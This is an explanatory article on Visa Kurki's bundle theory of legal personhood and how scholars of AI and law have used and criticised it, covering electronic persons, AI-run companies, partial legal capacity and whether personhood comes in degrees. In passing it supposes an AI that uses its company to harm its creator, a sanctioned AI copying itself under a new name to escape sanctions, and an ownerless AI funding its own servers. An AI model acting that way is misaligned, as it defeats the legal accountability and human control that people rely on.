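# How scholars of AI and law have received and criticised Visa Kurki's theory of legal personhood

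## What does Kurki's theory say, and how does he apply it to AI?

Legal personhood is the status the law gives to those it treats as persons. Western legal systems largely agree that every born human being is a natural person and that companies, states and similar bodies are artificial persons. What the status consists of is less settled. The question has become more important in practice as campaigners seek personhood for chimpanzees, legislatures grant it to rivers, and scholars and politicians discuss it for artificial intelligence.

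Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, rejects the usual answer. He outlined an alternative in a 2017 chapter, *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, developed it in the book *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), and restated it in a short introduction to the subject, *Legal Personhood* (2023). In the introduction, he separates four questions: what it means to be a legal person, which entities are legal persons, which can be, and which should be. His theory mainly answers the first. He also addresses the third to some extent, but leaves the fourth to others.

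### The Orthodox View

Kurki calls the usual view, which ties legal personhood to rights and duties, the Orthodox View. In its loosest version, anything that holds a legal right or bears a legal duty is a legal person. A stricter version requires both. A New York court relied on the strict version in 2014, when it refused chimpanzees the rights of persons because they cannot bear legal responsibilities; Kurki points out that infants would fail the same test. Lawyers in the civil-law tradition of continental Europe mostly learn a third version, which defines a legal person as whoever has the capacity to hold rights. The jurist Hans Kelsen went further and identified the person with the rights and duties themselves, so the human being is not part of his definition.

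Which entities meet these definitions depends on what a right is. The central kind is the claim-right, which corresponds to a duty someone else owes to its holder. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a claim-right to payment. According to the will theory of rights, he has it because he controls Maria's duty: he can demand the money or cancel the debt. According to the interest theory, he has it because payment typically serves his interests. The theories agree about debts between adults but disagree about beings that have interests and cannot make legal choices, such as animals and infants.

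Kurki's main objection to equating legal personhood with holding rights is that it conflicts with how lawyers use the term. Animal welfare statutes forbid some forms of cruelty, and on the interest theory these bans give animals rights. The law of the American South protected slaves in similar ways and also let them appeal against criminal convictions, which is a right even on the will theory. If holding any right makes someone a legal person, then animals are legal persons today and slaves were before the Civil War, but hardly any lawyer classifies them that way. *Why Things Can Hold Rights* makes the same argument about the beginning of life. Most jurists would say that a newborn child is a natural person and a foetus is not. But on the interest theory a foetus already has rights, for instance against certain forms of abortion, and on the will theory a newborn has none.

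The argument depends heavily on shared beliefs about who counts as a person. Someone willing to say that animals are already legal persons, only with very few rights, could keep the Orthodox View. Defenders of the capacity version can also resist the argument by denying that animals or slaves ever received the capacity. Kurki argues against that version separately. A general capacity for rights makes sense in private law, where people acquire rights and duties through later transactions. But a ban on murder protects people directly, without anyone first declaring them capable of protection. He imagines a woman, Solveig, who can own property and make contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequence. He thinks it would be odd to call her a legal person.

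### A bundle of incidents

Kurki models legal personhood on ownership, which many theorists analyse as a bundle of separable rights and duties. On his Bundle Theory, legal personhood is also a bundle, and he calls its parts incidents. *Legal Personhood* sets them out as follows.

| Part of the bundle | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Passive: substantive | Protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity; capacity to benefit from special rights, such as rights under a contract; capacity to own property; freedom from ownership by others |
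| Passive: remedies | Standing before courts and other officials; victim status in criminal law; capacity to suffer harms that the law recognises |
| Active: legal competences | Capacity to administer the other incidents without a representative, for example by entering into contracts |
| Active: legal responsibility | Liability in criminal law, tort law and other contexts |

A legal person holds many, but not necessarily all, of these incidents. Personhood is therefore a cluster concept, with some clear cases but no sharp boundary.

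Passive incidents require no ability to act, so an infant, such as Mari in Kurki's example, can have all of them. The law protects her life and liberty, no one can own her, and she can own property. Others can make contracts in her name. If someone injures her, her representative can sue on her behalf, and a serious enough injury makes her the victim of a crime. Almost no animal has any of this, even where a welfare statute protects it. Solveig, in her ordinary life as an adult, has everything Mari has and also the active incidents, which means she manages her own affairs and is legally responsible for what she does. Critics dispute both the idea that personhood comes in degrees and the line between passive and active incidents.

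If legal personhood requires a large part of the bundle, an entity can hold rights without being a legal person. Kurki calls any holder of rights or duties a legal subject, which includes animals under welfare law. He defines a legal thing as something that someone can own, so an entity can be neither a person nor a thing. The outlaw of medieval England was one example, since he had lost his rights but was nobody's property. Kurki admits that the Orthodox View is easier to explain and draws a clearer boundary.

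Kurki's concept of a "legal platform" also matters for AI. Lawyers use "legal person" both for an entity that has a status and for the set of legal positions attached to it. Kurki calls the set a legal platform. Suppose Mary founds a one-person company, Mary Inc. In Kurki's terms, she is now one person with two platforms, and she can sign contracts under either name. The positions within each platform are linked, so if she signs a bad contract as Mary, she may lose the house she owns as Mary. But the two platforms are separate, so the creditors of Mary Inc. cannot normally take that house.

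Kurki thinks there are limits on who can be a legal person. He bases them on what makes up the incidents of legal personhood, namely claim-rights, duties and competences (powers to change legal relations by acts such as contracting). Holding duties or competences requires some capacity for agency. Holding claim-rights normally requires what he calls ultimate value, the value of a being that matters for its own sake. Critics who think the law can make anything a person reject these limits.

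### Three contexts for AI

Legal personhood for AI was already a political issue when Kurki applied the theory to it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make them responsible for damage they cause. In "The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences", a chapter of the 2019 book, Kurki offers a structure for debating whether AIs should be legal persons, but declines at the outset to argue the question itself.

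Kurki assumes that "strong" AI, able to act like a human being in the relevant respects, will eventually arrive. It mostly doesn't matter whether such a system really thinks. Contracting with it makes sense if its business partners can rely on it to adjust its conduct to a contract it has signed. They can adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, and deal with the system as if it had beliefs and goals. The test is how a system performs, and AI systems can come to pass it. In a Finnish article published the year before, *Voiko tekoäly olla oikeussubjekti?* ("Can an artificial intelligence be a legal person?"), Kurki doubted that any AI existing at the time met his conditions for holding rights, duties or competences.

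Kurki distinguishes three contexts in which people ask about AI personhood, because different incidents matter in each. In the ultimate-value context, the question is whether an AI matters for its own sake and deserves protection as a child does. He takes no position on whether any AI could, but describes what would follow if one did. Suppose people come to believe that household robots feel pain, and the legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty to them. If the robots do have ultimate value, they now have rights under the interest theory and are therefore legal persons under the Orthodox View. Kurki would not call them legal persons, because their legal position would be like that of animals. They would probably become legal persons if no one could own them and the law protected them broadly, so that an attempt to shut one down counted as attempted homicide.

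The responsibility context concerns liability for harm. Kurki doubts that programming an AI to obey the law would make legal duties for it unnecessary, for several reasons. A programmer may refuse to do so, and instead build a trading system that weighs fines for insider dealing against profit. An AI may be wrong about what the law says. And some breaches leave everyone better off, as when a hotel moves a family to a cheaper room across the street to make space for a large party. Punishment could make sense for a system that weighs consequences, whether or not it can suffer or deserve anything, because the threat would change its calculation. A fine works only if the AI can own property. The threat of disabling it would work even if it could not, since a disabled system cannot reach its goals. This argument rests on deterrence alone, so it gives people who think punishment must be deserved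 no reason to accept punishing an AI.

The commercial context covers buying, selling and contracting, and here he thinks his theory has most to offer.

### From trading program to company without members

Writers on AI in commerce usually say that the law can treat an AI as a tool, as a representative of someone else, or as a legal person. Kurki finds this classification too coarse because it combines two things that can vary independently. Separateness concerns the platform, and is how far the assets and debts that the AI controls are distinct from its owner's. Independency is how far the AI can exercise its competences without supervision. A teenager, for example, has property of her own that her father's creditors cannot reach, but as her guardian he has some say over how she spends it.

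| Scale | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separateness | Unity: the AI is wholly part of its owner's platform | Partial separation: the AI controls a partly separate platform, which the owner can revoke | Total separation: the platform is completely separate and irrevocable |
| Independency | Assimilation: the law treats whatever the AI does as the act of its owner or operator | Dependency: someone can, for example, cancel the AI's contracts afterwards | Independency: the AI exercises its competences without supervision |

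A bank might use a computer program to trade shares, with most trades made without human involvement and faster than a human could follow. Every trade is still in the bank's name and binds the bank, and the program has no funds of its own. This arrangement is one of unity and assimilation, in which the program is a tool. If the bank made the program its representative, it could escape some contracts that exceeded the program's authority, and the arrangement would become one of dependency.

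If the bank sets up a subsidiary company and puts an AI in charge of it, the bank is no longer liable for the subsidiary's debts, so there is partial separation. The AI is dependent if a board can cancel its large trades, and independent if the bank does not intervene in individual trades at all. Either way, the bank can end the arrangement at any time. Kurki compares this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let his slave trade with. The master's liability was limited to the fund, and he could take it back at will. Like the slave, the AI is not a legal person, and the subsidiary it runs extends the bank's personhood.

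The Orthodox View has trouble reaching that result. The AI could decide whether to sue over a debt or waive it, which looks like a right on the will theory, and it would have duties distinct from the bank's. Kurki does regard ordinary companies as persons, even though they too have owners, because a company with many members embodies a collective project that no single member can normally revoke. A one-person company embodies no such project, and he denies that it is a person distinct from its owner.

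The last step comes from the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argued in 2015 that US law already lets someone found a limited liability company whose operating agreement commits it to whatever an algorithm decides. A uniform act allows such a company to exist for ninety days without members, to cover cases like the death of a sole owner. Bayern reads the limit as a default that the agreement can waive. The founder could then withdraw, leaving the company with no members and an AI in control. Kurki does not vouch for this account of company law and treats the case as a thought experiment. He says that if the arrangement works, the AI is a legal person. In his view, a slave who gained complete and irrevocable control of a company would also be a legal person, even if her legal name were now "Mary Inc." and she could not marry.

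This AI may have no more day-to-day freedom than the subsidiary's AI did, but nobody can take its platform away. The distinction therefore depends heavily on one incident, freedom from ownership, even though the theory does not require persons to have the whole bundle. The best defence is probably that an owner who can revoke the platform at will thereby controls everything else on it. In the Finnish article, Kurki called total separation with full independency a fairly clear case of personhood, and the cases between that and today's tools a grey area.

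### Claim-rights without ultimate value

Bayern's AI-run company creates a difficulty for Kurki. Someone who contracts with it owes it money, and that duty corresponds to a claim-right. But the holder of a claim-right must normally have ultimate value, and the AI need not have any.

Kurki answers by appealing to the role of administrator. A foundation might exist to preserve an old manuscript, yet be run by board members who do not care about the manuscript at all. Each of them still has an interest, as administrator, in doing the job without interference, and that interest passes to whoever holds the post next. An AI could hold the post, and its claim-rights would then rest on the foundation's purpose, which human beings thought worthwhile. If the rules required the AI to be replaced with a newer model every five years, the old model would lose those rights when it was replaced.

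He extends this to business with an example. An unpopular property tycoon wants to stimulate the economy of a district where he owns land, but nobody there will deal with him. So he endows a company, AI Inc., gives it that purpose, and uses Bayern's method to leave an AI in control of it. When Elisabeth contracts to pay AI Inc. $5,000, the claim-right belongs to AI Inc. and not to the tycoon, who gains from the company's success only as any other local landowner would.

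Kurki then considers a harder case, in which a programming error makes the AI use the company for ends that harm its creator and everyone else, and nobody revokes the arrangement. The AI no longer serves any human project, but Kurki thinks it keeps its claim-rights as long as the legal system recognises its contracts. When a law names an idol as a person, he can attribute the platform to the idol's human administrator, but the AI's platform cannot be attributed to anyone else, and a contractual duty owed to nobody would make little sense. His argument began from human interests but now rests on the need to make sense of contract law, which is a weaker basis for someone who holds that legislators cannot make just anything a person. Kurki adds that a legal system would probably be committing a moral error if it let such an AI enjoy the protections of personhood, which is the closest the chapter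 comes to saying what the law should do.

### What the 2023 book changes

In a November 2023 talk, *Legal Personhood for AI systems*, Kurki still complained that many who discuss AI personhood take the Orthodox View for granted.

The AI part of *Legal Personhood* keeps the three contexts and notes that they overlap. For example, an AI that had to pay compensation would need property, so the responsibility context overlaps with the commercial one. Kurki now applies the 2019 chapter's two scales to active personhood in general, rather than to commerce. The main change is a third scale, independency of responsibility, which measures how far the AI itself is held responsible for what it does. At the lowest level, the law treats anything the AI does as the act of its owner or operator. At the middle level, the AI is responsible in some cases and others, such as its programmers, are responsible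 in the rest. At the top level, the AI is responsible in virtually all cases. The third scale is useful because the two kinds of independency can differ. A legal system could, for instance, let an AI conclude contracts unsupervised and still hold its owner liable for every harm.

The book discusses only briefly whether an AI can be a person at all. It names AI systems as a possible third case alongside sentient beings and group agents, and does not repeat the argument about administrators. It again takes no position on whether AIs should be persons.

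The new material concerns two supposed AI persons that already exist. Saudi Arabia reportedly gave citizenship to a robot named Sophia, which Kurki dismisses as a marketing stunt in the absence of evidence to the contrary. He takes the second case more seriously. A Virginia statute gives delivery robots on pavements "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", and the philosopher David Gunkel reads this as a real grant of rights. Kurki suspects that it is shorthand for applying the pedestrian rules to robots, and notes that the same code refers to the rights of bicycles. Even on Gunkel's reading, the robots would lack almost every incident in the bundle. For example, a driver who ran one over would presumably have to compensate its owner rather than the robot.

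## How have writers on AI and law used the theory?

*Of, for, and by the people* (2017), an influential argument against legal personhood for AI, is older than Kurki's book. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant wrote it in response to the European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons. They cite nothing by Kurki, although the volume Kurki edited with Tomasz Pietrzykowski on the personhood of animals, AI and the unborn came out the same year. Kurki's AI chapter does cite Bryson, but for an earlier essay, "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010).

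### The case against electronic persons

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant accept that a legislature could make a machine a legal person, but they worry that people would use such machines to escape liability. They point to the International Tin Council, an organisation through which a group of states tried to corner the world tin market. The Council ran up debts in its own name and became insolvent when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors had dealt with the Council, not the states behind it, and the House of Lords found no way to make those states pay. A business that did its riskiest work through an electronic person could leave its victims in the same position.

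Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable, but they rarely do, and a robot that acts without instructions may have no one behind it to hold liable. The robot could have money of its own, but that money could run out. The three authors think that the other ways of holding a bankrupt human to account, from an apology to prison, would not work on a machine. They also see no moral need to take the risk, because no existing robot clearly has moral rights and people can choose not to build one that does.

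Kurki's scales help show how much of this worry is about personhood. In his bank example, separating the assets is enough to protect the bank from the subsidiary's debts, so a legislature that refused to create electronic persons would still have to deal with the problem. Having no one behind the machine is a different problem, which arises near the top of both scales, in cases like Bayern's company without members. Kurki's argument about deterrence addresses only part of this second problem, because disabling a system would not compensate anyone.

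The three authors' view of legal personhood is closer to Kurki's than their conclusion suggests. They call legal personhood divisible, and recommend that anyone considering it for robots go through the possible rights and duties one at a time. They cite as a precedent an International Court of Justice opinion that the United Nations could bring a claim against a state without having all the rights of a state. They even suggest that an entity can be more or less of a legal person, depending on how many rights and obligations it has.

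Their definition, however, is a version of the Orthodox View. Their version defines a legal person as a subject of rights and duties, and giving an entity either is enough to make it one. Even Kurki's imagined Robot Welfare Act would therefore create legal persons, though only barely.

Bryson has since hardened her position. In 2017 she and her co-authors allowed that the benefits of legal personhood for artefacts might, in theory, justify the costs. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, a blog post of May 2026, she still refers to the 2017 article, but she now holds that nobody can build an artefact that is the peer of a human being, so giving any artefact legal personhood would break justice and democracy. She also argues that if people gave responsibility to something that a manufacturer can copy quickly, it would become "just a vector of power for capital".

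The post does not mention Kurki, but his theory is compatible with her conclusion. He doesn't require a legal person to be anyone's peer. A company is a legal person, and few people would call it the equal of a human being. Her objection is about what the law should do, a question he leaves to others.

### When any set of rights counts as a bundle

The idea that personhood is divisible has become common in writing about AI, but "bundle" often means only a set of rights and duties. *Legal Personhood—Bundle Theory* (August 2025), part of a series on the online forum LessWrong, uses the name "Bundle Theory" for the idea that each kind of legal person has its own bundle of rights and duties. It does not mention Kurki. As evidence that courts think this way, it quotes two New York decisions in animal cases that link personhood to the ability to take on duties. Kurki uses one of them, the 2014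 chimpanzee decision, as an example of the view he opposes.

The series also uses the bundle metaphor differently from Kurki. Its author is interested in how rights and duties come together. For example, nobody can have the right to sue without also having to obey the court when someone else sues them. Infants, who have rights without duties, appear as an exception. Kurki uses the metaphor to show that someone can hold some parts of the bundle without the others, and infants are a central case for him. One reader of the post objected that courts actually look at what a candidate is capable of, and that the bundle is just a convenient list of things to check. The author replied that bundling is a way courts and scholars look at personhood, not a feature of personhood itself.

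Writers who cite Kurki only for the word "bundle" can end up with the Orthodox View, the position he wrote the book to replace, if they treat personhood as whatever rights and duties an entity happens to have. On that definition, an animal whose only legal protection is a cruelty statute is a legal person with a tiny bundle.

### A status short of personhood

Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, use similar vocabulary but distinguish the two ideas. Their thinnest notion of personality, which they call legal subjectivity, applies to anything that has, or could acquire, at least one right or duty. Thicker statuses each carry their own rights and duties. Human beings have the broadest status, companies a narrower one, and unborn children or animals might have one narrower still. Kurki later took up the terms "thin"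 and "thick". Their legal subjectivity is almost the same as his category of legal subjects, except that he would not call it a kind of personality.

Novelli and colleagues analyse a thick status by asking what triggers it, what follows from it, and what reasons lie behind it. For example, Jane Doe has legal personality because she is a human being, and it allows her to make contracts. The reason behind these rules is the assumption that she can understand an agreement and act on it. Novelli and colleagues think disputes about who should be a legal person are mainly about such background reasons, which include agency, sentience, vulnerability and economic convenience. No single reason settles the matter, and a reason that justifies legal personhood in commercial law may not justify it in criminal law.

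They propose a transitional status for AI. They consider only systems that choose their own means to a goal, such as advanced trading bots and care robots, not ones like translation software. They argue that courts should not make these systems legal persons by interpretation, because the choice is political and the systems differ too much from existing legal persons. In the meantime, the law could treat these systems as legal subjects. Italian courts have done something similar for the unborn child, who is not a person under Italy's Civil Code but whose injury can still give rise to damages. The status might give an AI's contracts legal effect and cap its owner's liability. It would also let each European country keep its own conception of personhood. Diana Mocanu, who treats personhood as a gradient in her own theory, endorsed the framework with some clarifications, according to a later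 LessWrong post, *Legal Personhood for Models Novelli et al and Mocanu*.

Some writers on AI and law cite Kurki's book in footnotes for the ideas that legal personality is a cluster and that legal persons differ from legal platforms. His text supports both ideas, but not their view of where full personality begins. Their central notion of personality is the general ability to acquire economic rights and obligations, and by that standard even Solveig, whom anyone may kill, is a legal person.

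Novelli and colleagues suggest that an AI might be moving from legal subjectivity to full personality if the law limited its owners' liability to the resources they had committed to it. Kurki compares a nearly identical arrangement to the Roman *peculium*, but he does not count the AI in it as a person.

### Taking the bundle apart

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, use the theory more freely in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They treat personhood as a bundle of obligations, including what an entity owes others and what others owe it. The bundle needs an "address", such as a name or a registration, so that people can identify the entity and hold it to account. They write that their position resembles Kurki's but puts more emphasis on how flexible and varied bundles can be. They draw more closely on the political economist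 Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed how communities split ownership into parts, so that someone may use land but not sell it. Similarly, an AI could be subject to sanctions without having a vote, or make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

They are most concerned about an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it causes harm, there is nobody to sue. They doubt that requiring every AI to have a responsible owner would solve this, since owners die or hide behind anonymous companies. They draw instead on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize an AI's funds or stop it from operating. AIs might have to register before doing business and set aside capital as a "digital *peculium*". The system would also have to stop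 a sanctioned AI from copying itself and starting again under a new name.

Other AIs might need protection more than sanctions. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that has spent decades with an AI trained on a dead matriarch's diaries and messages, and now regards it as an ancestor. They base the example on New Zealand's Whanganui River, which the local Māori people regard as an ancestor and which became a legal person in 2017. The family's case for protecting the AI would not depend on whether deleting it caused it pain.

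Kurki's theory supports this method of asking which incidents an AI needs for which purpose. It gives less support to calling every result personhood. A ship that a court can arrest still has an owner, and it lacks nearly everything on Kurki's list. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard 2025), which cites Kurki only in footnotes, denies that lawsuits against ships treat the ship as a person, because their purpose is to reach absent or unknown owners. The ownerless AI is a better candidate for personhood. If it could hold property, make contracts and appear in court, and nobody could take these powers away at will, it would resemble Bayern's company without members, which Kurki accepts as a case of AI personhood.

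Leibo and colleagues use some of Kurki's more specific ideas loosely. They describe registration as a step towards creating what Kurki calls a "responsibility context", but for Kurki a context is a setting in which people ask about personhood, not something a legislature creates. They also place under his commercial context the argument that sanctions work on AIs with property because those AIs have something to lose. Kurki makes much the same point about fines when he discusses responsibility, though he also says that the contexts overlap. Their use of the medieval outlaw is closer to his. On their account, an AI that lost its registration would be a digital outlaw, and others would refuse to deal with it and might be free to seize its assets.

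Leibo and colleagues differ more deeply from Kurki in treating moral and legal personhood as the same kind of thing. They think a community confers moral personhood through informal norms and legal personhood through explicit rules. Kurki's theory is about legal personhood, which he does not think a community can confer on just anything.

### The company as a model

Companies are legal persons without being conscious, which makes them an obvious model for AI. Raskulla (2023), in *Hybrid theory of corporate legal personhood and its application to artificial intelligence*, combines three traditional accounts of what a company is: a real entity in its own right, an aggregate of the people who make it up, and an artificial creation of the state. Raskulla applies all three to AI and considers that AI may be too autonomous for legal personhood. The article lists Kurki's book in its references,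 but it cannot be based on his theory, because it adopts a legalistic position in which anything can be a legal person, and Kurki rejects that premise.

Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that companies are a poor comparison for AI systems, because others can ultimately trace a company's decisions to the human beings in it, whereas the makers of an AI system may not understand what it does. He concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons today but that none should, for reasons similar to those of Bryson, Diamantis and Grant. If a self-driving car were liable for its own accidents, for example, its manufacturer could tell victims to sue the car, which would own nothing. He prefers strict duties of oversight and a requirement to have money available to cover possible harm.

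Chesterman cites Kurki mostly in footnotes. One of them cites him for the claim that states could give AI systems some kind of personality, a claim Kurki would accept only within limits. The main text names Kurki once, among philosophers who have speculated that superintelligent machines could develop awareness and empathy. That describes Kurki's AI chapter poorly, since he focuses there on how machines perform and largely sets aside what goes on inside them.

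Brensing, an independent researcher, draws the opposite lesson from company law in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026). He argues that nobody can rule out consciousness in advanced AI, and that treating a conscious system as an object could do grave and irreversible harm, while recognising an unconscious one would mostly bring expense and legal complication. He therefore proposes limited legal personhood that does not depend on settling whether an AI is conscious. Each AI would act through an operating company with a defined purpose. A holding company under human control would sit above the operating company and could veto the AI's decisions or shut the AI down. Brensing reports that a pilot using EU limited companies is under development.

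Brensing cites Kurki for the view that legal personhood is a functional construct rather than a metaphysical property, and that it consists of legal positions that can vary with their purpose. He describes the components fairly, but the word "functional" makes the theory sound more permissive than it is. Kurki explains what personhood consists of but does not say that lawmakers may arrange it however they find useful. Brensing is also right that companies are legal persons without being conscious. For Kurki, though, an ordinary company is a person distinct from its owners because it embodies a collective human project, which an AI does not automatically have.

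Brensing's citation of Kurki on ownership is the one that Kurki's text supports least. Brensing argues that once an AI pursues its own goals and reasons strategically, owning it would mean treating an actor as an object. He calls this incompatible with modern theories of personhood and property, including Kurki's. Yet Kurki's theory allows for actors who have owners, such as a slave who trades or an AI that runs a bank's subsidiary. Under the theory, the law can grant or withhold freedom from ownership. There may be good moral reasons not to own such a being, but they have to come from outside the theory.

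By Kurki's standards, Brensing's design does not make the AI a legal person either. The holding company can shut the AI down, so the AI controls at most a platform that someone else can revoke, like the AI in the bank's subsidiary. The same arrangement lets Brensing reply to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that they have in mind a scheme that replaces human responsibility, whereas in his the holding company remains liable. If it remains liable for everything, victims have someone to sue, but the AI's own personhood adds little to their protection. Elsewhere, however, Brensing relies on courts to look behind the operating company when someone uses it to avoid legal obligations. Courts seldom do this, so the original objection applies again.

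## Does legal personhood come in degrees, and does the passive and active split hold?

If legal personhood is a bundle, an AI system could hold only a few of its incidents. German law has a roughly similar status called *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. Its holder has only the rights and duties that specific rules provide. Jurists defined it in the 1930s, and the Nazi state used a distorted version to take rights away from Jews. Courts still use the concept in judgments about unborn children and companies that are not yet registered. In 2020 the legal scholar Jan-Erik Schirmer proposed it for AI systems, which he sees as "sophisticated servants" that need only the capacities their work requires.

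### Partial legal capacity and the gradient

Schirmer's proposal is attractive because an AI with partial legal capacity starts with no rights or duties, and the legislature has to justify each one it adds. If the legislature instead made AI systems full legal persons, it would have to explain why they could not also have workers' rights or constitutional rights.

In *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, Mocanu (2022) uses the Bundle Theory to interpret this status. On that theory, partial capacity can count as personhood with a smaller bundle, whereas lawyers who think everything is either a person or a thing must treat it as an anomaly. She thinks the existence of such a flexible status also supports the theory. The support is limited, because a defender of the Orthodox View could accept the same cases and say that an unregistered company is a legal person with few rights.

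Mocanu then argues that if removing one incident from a bundle always leaves a bundle, no single incident can mark the point where personhood begins, and any threshold looks arbitrary. This is the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap. She also dislikes the suggestion that the items in a bundle have nothing in common until someone ties them together. She prefers a gradient, which she compares to systems that define a colour by how much of each component it contains. On this view, the kinds of incidents an entity has matter as well as their number, and an entity can be a legal person for some purposes only.

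For AI, those purposes would depend on a system's function, meaning what people use it to do. To prevent abuse, a public register could record each system's functions and the capacities it needs for them. Mocanu calls her ideas incipient, and she doesn't say which incidents any particular system should have.

Kurki had already accepted in his 2019 book that legal personhood has no exact border, so the paradox does not contradict anything he claims. A gradient faces the same paradox, because no point on it marks where an AI becomes a legal person. Kurki's theory also already gives some incidents more weight than others, since he defines a cluster by a weighted list of criteria. He and Mocanu disagree only about what to call an entity with a small set of incidents. Mocanu is willing to call it a legal person for a particular purpose, whereas Kurki would usually call it a legal subject.

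Kurki relies mainly on history to support the claim that personhood comes in degrees. Under the English doctrine of coverture, a married woman's legal status largely merged into her husband's, yet he needed her consent to dispose of her land. Slaves in the American South were non-persons for most purposes but could face criminal prosecution. A yes-or-no concept represents such cases badly, as it does the slow improvement in women's status. These examples show that legal status has come in degrees, but they are weaker evidence that personhood does, because one could also describe married women as full legal persons whom the law denied many rights.

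Another question is what the degrees measure. Wojtczak (2021), in *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with legal subjectivity*, accepts the "general spirit" of the Bundle Theory but not all its details, though she does not list the ones she rejects. Two differences are clear. She treats "legal subject" and "legal person" as the same thing, and her test for that status is participation in social life rather than sentience or reason.

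Wojtczak agrees that legal personhood comes in degrees, in the sense that lawmakers can add or remove individual rights, duties and competences. But she warns against ranking entities by their likeness to human beings, with animals at the bottom, then today's AI, then companies, and humans at the top. The warning also applies to the gradient metaphor, which can suggest a single scale. A company can own land, and an animal has protection from cruelty that no company needs, so neither simply ranks above the other.

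Wojtczak's own test produces some unexpected results. A man in a coma still participates in social life because he is someone's brother and husband. A fully autonomous car is only a means of transport, while a closely supervised chatbot that talks someone into signing a contract has a social role. She concludes that some kind of legal subjectivity for AI is inescapable, and that legislators can limit it to whatever is useful and safe. She disagrees with Kurki about who can qualify for legal personhood, but she leaves his account of what it consists of largely intact and relies on it when she proposes to give AI some incidents and not others.

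### Are any incidents indispensable?

Kurki has called his claim that legal personhood is a cluster of incidents the most original part of his theory. Hermansson (2023) argues in *Structuring Concepts of Legal Personhood* that this claim is untenable. He reasons that if no incident is necessary, then for each incident there should be some legal person who lacks it. He looks for legal persons who lack standing, the capacity to benefit from contracts, or the capacity to own property, and finds none.

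Kurki imagines a case in which animals become legal persons with strong protection and some standing in court, but without property. Hermansson answers that a theory should not obscure how the law works now in order to fit hypothetical cases. He also sees little point in a legal person whose rights nobody could enforce. His practical complaint is that if personhood has no necessary parts, a lawyer who learns that something is a legal person cannot infer that it can sue.

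He proposes a concept of legal personhood with two layers. The core, which every legal person must have, is what someone needs to function in property law, broadly understood. It includes the ability to hold and transfer property, make contracts, answer for breaches and damage, and go to court, if necessary through a representative. The second layer is a looser bundle of typical but optional incidents, such as protection of life, victim status and criminal responsibility.

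Hermansson's survey is good evidence about current law, but it does not prove that the core is necessary, since a future legal person could lack a feature that every existing one has. He also mentions a legal concept, employment, that works without any necessary condition. Swedish courts decide who is an employee by weighing several factors, none of them decisive, and employment still has definite legal consequences.

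His complaint about inference is harder to answer. Folková (2024), in *Beyond Dualism(s)*, notes that Kurki gives no clear minimum for legal personhood. Kurki says the incidents belong together because they fulfil their social function only in combination. That may explain why they usually occur together, but a judge could not use it to decide whether a candidate who lacks one of them is still a person.

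The two-layer concept has its own problem. Solveig, whom anyone may kill, would be a legal person as long as she could go to court. The core also leaves out freedom from ownership, so an AI that traded and litigated in its own name would seem to qualify even if somebody owned it, although Hermansson does not draw that conclusion.

### The line between passive and active

Folková questions the dualisms between subject and object and between mind and matter, not Kurki's division between passive and active personhood, although her title suggests otherwise. She is interested in new materialism, a philosophical movement that treats matter as active and agency as arising from relations between things. If agency does not belong to separate individuals, it is harder to say which incidents of legal personhood require it. Folková does not use this to criticise Kurki. She praises the precision of his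 analysis and says that the wider consequences of new materialism for legal theory remain to be explored. A review from animal law, *The Bundle or Cluster Theory of Legal Personhood*, calls Kurki's division of the incidents "extremely helpful".

Kurki took the terms "passive" and "active" from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, and has a good reason to prefer them to the usual term, "legal capacity", which has two meanings. In civil-law countries even an infant has legal capacity, because it can hold rights. In disability law, the term often means the power to decide one's own affairs. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities promises disabled people both recognition as persons before the law and "legal capacity". Kurki reads the first promise as passive personhood and the second as an incident of active personhood.

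Some incidents of legal personhood have both passive and active aspects, so the incidents do not divide neatly into two groups. Kurki classes standing as passive, but Hermansson describes how Kurki divides it into having a claim that the courts will recognise, which an infant can have, and the competence to start proceedings, which an infant lacks. Ownership divides in the same way, since a child can own a house without being able to sell it. Hermansson's core also does not follow Kurki's division, because it groups contracting and liability with ownership and standing.

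Human beings start with the passive incidents of legal personhood, whereas an AI would more likely start with active ones, because people would want it to trade. But an AI trading on its own behalf could hardly make contracts without also being able to benefit from them and own what it buys, and Kurki lists both as passive incidents. It would not need the passive incidents that protect life and liberty. The division is therefore useful for sorting the reasons for granting incidents, since some incidents depend on what an entity can do and others do not, but it is less useful for dividing them into two groups that a legislature could grant separately.

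### Would fundamental rights be a simpler test?

The *Symposium on the theory of legal personhood* (2021) contained six papers on Kurki's book and a rejoinder by him. In one of the papers, *Shaving Ockham*, Fasel argues that the Bundle Theory is needlessly complicated. He was writing about animals, so applying his argument to AI is an inference.

Fasel begins by objecting that Kurki unfairly presents two American animal lawyers, Steven Wise and Gary Francione, as defenders of the Orthodox View. Both think that a being can have some rights without being a person. Wise accepts that cruelty statutes have already given animals some legal rights, but he campaigns for "dignity rights" such as liberty and bodily integrity. Francione similarly distinguishes the weak rights that animals have from "respect-based" rights, which prevent others from treating the holder merely as a means.

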